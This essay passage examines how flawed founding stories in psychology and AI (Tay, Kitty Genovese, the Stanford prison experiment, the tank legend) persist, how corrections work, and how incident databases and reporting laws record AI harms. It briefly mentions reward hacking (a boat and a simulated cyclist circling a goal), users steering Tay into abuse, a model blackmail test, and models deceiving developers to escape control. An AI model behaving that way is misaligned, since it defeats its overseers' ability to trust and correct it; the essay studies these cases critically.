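Getting a story's cause wrong can do harm even if its general lesson is true, because people choose remedies according to what they think went wrong. Tay's successors need a filter on what they learn if Tay learned racism from its users, but if users mostly dictated the abuse through a leftover command, developers should delete that command instead.

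Imagine that a company's new bot would otherwise publish 1,000 abusive posts. In one case, users dictate 800 of them, 150 come from old text, and the bot learns 50 from users. In the other, users dictate 50, 150 still come from old text, and the bot learns 800 from users. These figures are invented.

| Remedy | Posts stopped if most are dictated | Posts stopped if most are learned |
|---|---|---|
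| Perfect filter on what the bot learns | 50 | 800 |
| Deleting the repeat command | 800 | 50 |
| Check on every post that catches 70 percent | 700 | 700 |

A company that considers the two cases equally likely should expect either of the first two remedies to stop 425 posts on average, while the imperfect check stops 700 in both cases. Admitting that nobody knows the cause is therefore useful in practice, because it gives the company a reason to look for remedies that work under several explanations, which it wouldn't have if it were sure Tay learned from its users.

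A weak example also makes people trust a field less, especially when critics find the fault first. A *Washington Post* fact check of the bridge story corrected a cabinet secretary and the *Post*'s own journalists. Popular versions of the CAPTCHA story were easy for Summerfield and colleagues to fault in their critique of research on scheming, although ARC Evals had published an accurate account. Readers who discover that an author's opening example is wrong have good reason to be less confident in the claims they can't check.

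### The 38 witnesses

Psychologists have dealt with weak founding examples for much longer. On 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York. Two weeks later the *New York Times* reported that 38 citizens had watched for more than half an hour and none had telephoned the police during the attack. The story prompted Bibb Latané and John Darley to run the experiments that demonstrated the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present.

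*The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) compares the story with the trial transcript and other legal documents. Nobody has ever produced a list of the 38 witnesses. Five people from the apartments overlooking the street testified, and three of them had seen Genovese with her killer, Moseley. None reported seeing a stabbing. One had scared Moseley off by shouting, and Genovese then got up and walked round the corner. Moseley killed her in a stairwell that only one of the known witnesses could see into. A man who was 15 at the time later swore that his father had called the police after the first attack.

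People outside psychology were the first to find these faults. A *Daily News* reporter questioned the number of witnesses in 1984, and Joseph De May, a lawyer and local historian, later worked through the original article line by line. Forty-three years after the murder, Manning and colleagues examined ten of the most popular undergraduate textbooks and found the story in all of them. According to an article from McGill University, the *Times* revisited its coverage after 52 years and mislabelled the street in a photograph.

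The case for the bystander effect doesn't depend on the Kitty Genovese story, because the evidence comes from experiments. Manning and colleagues argue that the story still did damage by encouraging psychologists to see groups as an obstacle to helping, which delayed research on how groups can encourage it. This is plausible but hard to check, since we don't know what psychologists would have studied without the story.

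### The Stanford prison experiment

In 1971 Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. Teachers have used the result as evidence that a role and a uniform can make ordinary people cruel. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article on social psychology, describes archival evidence that the guards had been coached in how to create fear, boredom and powerlessness, including details such as blindfolds and strip searches. Yet the published conclusion was that their aggression was a natural consequence of wearing the uniform.

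In *Philip Zimbardo's Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Zimbardo pointed out that the study was planned for two weeks but ended after six days because many of the guards and prisoners reacted so badly. That is evidence that the situation became harmful, but it doesn't show whether the role of guard or the coaching caused the harm.

Thibault Le Texier published his archival research on the Stanford Prison Experiment as a French book in 2018 and summarised it in *American Psychologist* the next year. By then, critics had been raising doubts about the experiment for decades. The Stanford Daily's *Unchaining the Stanford Prison Experiment* reports that some of them wondered why the reckoning had taken so long. Textbooks are part of the reason. The Psychologist reported that Richard Griggs examined 13 leading American textbooks for a 2014 study and found that 11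 covered the experiment, five of them without any criticism.

A contributor to Macmillan Learning's teaching website suggests keeping the experiment but changing what it teaches. The guards believed they were assisting the experimenters, so the study can show how people behave when they think they know what a researcher wants. Changing the lesson is often better than dropping the example when the event was real and only the explanation was wrong. Teachers could likewise use the blackmail test to show how much a scenario can influence a model.

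Textbooks have improved slowly. Dolan (2026), in *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates*, describes a study in which Jeffrey Brown and Christopher Ferguson rated 16 introductory textbooks available in 2018 and 18 collected in 2023. Coverage of the Genovese story became more accurate, while coverage of corporal punishment and brain plasticity became more biased. Many publishers removed troublesome topics. This stops a textbook from spreading the error, but Brown and Ferguson consider it a missed opportunity to teach students how science changes.

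### What makes a correction work

Psychologists have also tested corrections in experiments. In a typical one, participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and some later read that this was untrue. All of them then answer questions about the fire, such as what could have caused its explosions. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* summarises the usual result. People who read a correction rely on the false cause less than people who don't, but often more than people who never heard of it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

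A likely reason is that a correction leaves a gap. Without the liquids, the fire has no cause, and people seem to prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, a review of the research, therefore advises filling the gap with another explanation. According to *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, two meta-analyses confirm that an alternative explanation strengthens a correction, though it rarely removes the false claim's influence entirely.

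A good correction of the Tay story would say both that nobody has shown Tay learned racism from its users and that users probably dictated much of the abuse. Without the second point, people will still wonder why Tay praised Hitler.

However, an unfounded explanation may fill the gap just as well, like the misplaced decimal point in the spinach story. People who correct a story should therefore say how strong the evidence is for the new explanation, as well as what is wrong with the old one. Sometimes they will have to leave the gap open. For example, there is no known failure of a tank detector to explain, so any alternative cause would also be invented.

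*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-tracking study, found that corrections worked better when they explicitly reminded readers of the original claim. This contradicts the worry some writers have that repeating a false story to correct it will make it more familiar and so more believable. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that giving a detailed reason also helps, while a correction's tone seems to make little difference.

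The evidence is mixed on whether false claims about a person persist. *Did he or didn't he* discusses the possibility that they persist only when they fit what else people know about the person. If so, the racial version of the bridge story will be especially hard to qualify, because it fits everything else people hear about Robert Moses's views.

These experiments mostly use invented events that participants read about once. A lecturer who has taught the bridges story for twenty years and built lessons around it is likely to be harder to persuade.

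### Debunkings that claim too much

A field can also make the opposite mistake of accepting a debunking too quickly. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) is a classic study of a small group that expected aliens to rescue it from a flood on 21 December 1954. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter observed the group undercover and reported that believers sought converts after the flood did not come. In 2026 T. Kelly used newly opened files to argue that the group had sought converts long before the predicted date and gave up its beliefs afterwards. Kelly also wrote that the three men had deliberately misrepresented the facts.

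Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, accept that the book may be distorted but deny that the files prove intent. At about four o'clock one morning, the group's leader showed Riecken a confusing message and said it must come from a very high "density". Riecken replied that it was "pretty dense all right". Kelly treats the episode as evidence of deliberate misconduct, while Baggio and Amouroux think Riecken may just have been tired and irritable. They also quote five passages in which he avoided receiving or interpreting messages for the group.

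Their objection resembles the main objection to the bridge story. But one can nearly always think of an innocent explanation, and a possible explanation isn't necessarily a likely one. Kelly helped by putting copies of the files online, so readers can judge for themselves.

Some corrections of the Genovese story also go too far. The McGill article says that people helped as best they could, given what they had witnessed. But Charles Skoller, an assistant district attorney at the time, said that more than 38 people might have heard the screams, and that prosecutors kept two witnesses out of court because their "horrible conduct" could distract the jury. The *Times* was wrong about the 38 eyewitnesses, but it doesn't follow that every neighbour behaved well. The Stanford Daily similarly reports a worry that headlines about Zimbardo's "sham" were as crude as the earlier praise.

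People are also more likely to check stories they dislike. Suppose two rival camps each have 20 favourite stories, and 5 in each set are false. If only one camp investigates, and checks only its rival's stories, the public will learn of five false stories, all from the same side. Those findings would all be correct, but anyone who used them to compare the two camps would wrongly conclude that one camp's stories were much less reliable.

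The textbook study shows how hard this is to avoid. Brown and Ferguson had a personal interest in video game violence, which they thought textbooks covered badly. To avoid relying on their own opinions, they asked professors to name poorly covered topics. This was sensible, but only 34 of 393 replied, and professors with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Brown acknowledges that the ratings are two people's judgement. It would be fairer to choose stories by how often a field cites them, before anyone knows which are false.

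### Databases, records and reporting duties

The AI Incident Database shows how a legend can enter the statistics. Its entry *Image Classification of Battle Tanks* lists the tank story as Incident 29 and calls it "potentially apocryphal", but names the United States government as the developer, deployer and victim. The entry dates the incident to 20 September 2011 and marks the date as not estimated, but that is the date of a comment, quoted by Branwen, in which Thom Blake called the story "Probably apocryphal". One of the entry's three reports is Branwen's essay, which calls the story an urban legend.

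The AI Incident Database (2022) reclassified several entries that no longer met its definition of an incident because they described no actual harm. One was a set of computer-written Christmas carols, which "was designed to be humorous and is in fact humorous." The editors also named the tank story as a candidate for reclassification, but it was still listed as an incident in 2026. The boat is still listed too, although OpenAI called its behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game.

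It would be better to mark Incident 29 as a legend and leave it out of the totals than to delete it, because people who look up the story would still find the evidence against it. Databases could also mark entries that have only one original source, such as the boat story.

A more serious case shows why such labels matter. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) describes a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026 that killed 165 to 180 civilians. It blames an American military AI system, "reportedly Claude". A separate entry for what appears to be the same strike, OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), blames Project Maven, a system it attributes to Palantir. An AI wrote both summaries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view.

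The two entries may be compatible, because a military system can contain another company's model, but a researcher who counted entries would count one strike twice. The cause is also uncertain. The first summary mentions outdated data and maps, which could also have misled a human planner, and neither summary describes how anyone chose the target. People will probably cite this strike for years in arguments about AI in war, so the field should establish now what the software did.

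Sourced lists of reward hacking are more useful than most incident counts because readers can trace each example to its origin. Branwen's list includes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned reward for moving towards a goal but received no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal. This case is similar to the boat example and comes from a research paper.

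Access to the original record seems to shorten the life of an error, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look.

| Error | Record that exposed it | Approximate time to a detailed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Main motive for the Hugging Face break-in | Agents' transcripts, which OpenAI showed to outside investigators | 5 weeks |
| Extra reoffenders in the COMPAS data | ProPublica's public file | 3 years |
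| The 38 witnesses | Trial transcript and other legal documents | 40 years |
| Spontaneous cruelty at Stanford | University archive | 47 years |

Four chosen cases can't establish a rule, and the Genovese trial transcript existed throughout those 40 years. But in both of the quicker corrections, the organisation responsible for the error gave other people the material they needed to find it.

Governments now require companies to report some incidents. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. Serious incidents include deaths, grave harm to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure.

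A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but not deception that a test was designed to produce. Companies therefore have to separate arranged behaviour from spontaneous behaviour, a distinction people often leave out when they retell the blackmail test.

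Neither the boat nor Tay would have met California's definition, because they injured nobody and did not deceive their developers. The law also exempts the companies' reports from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. The summaries could eventually show how often serious incidents occur, but readers won't be able to use them to check any particular story.
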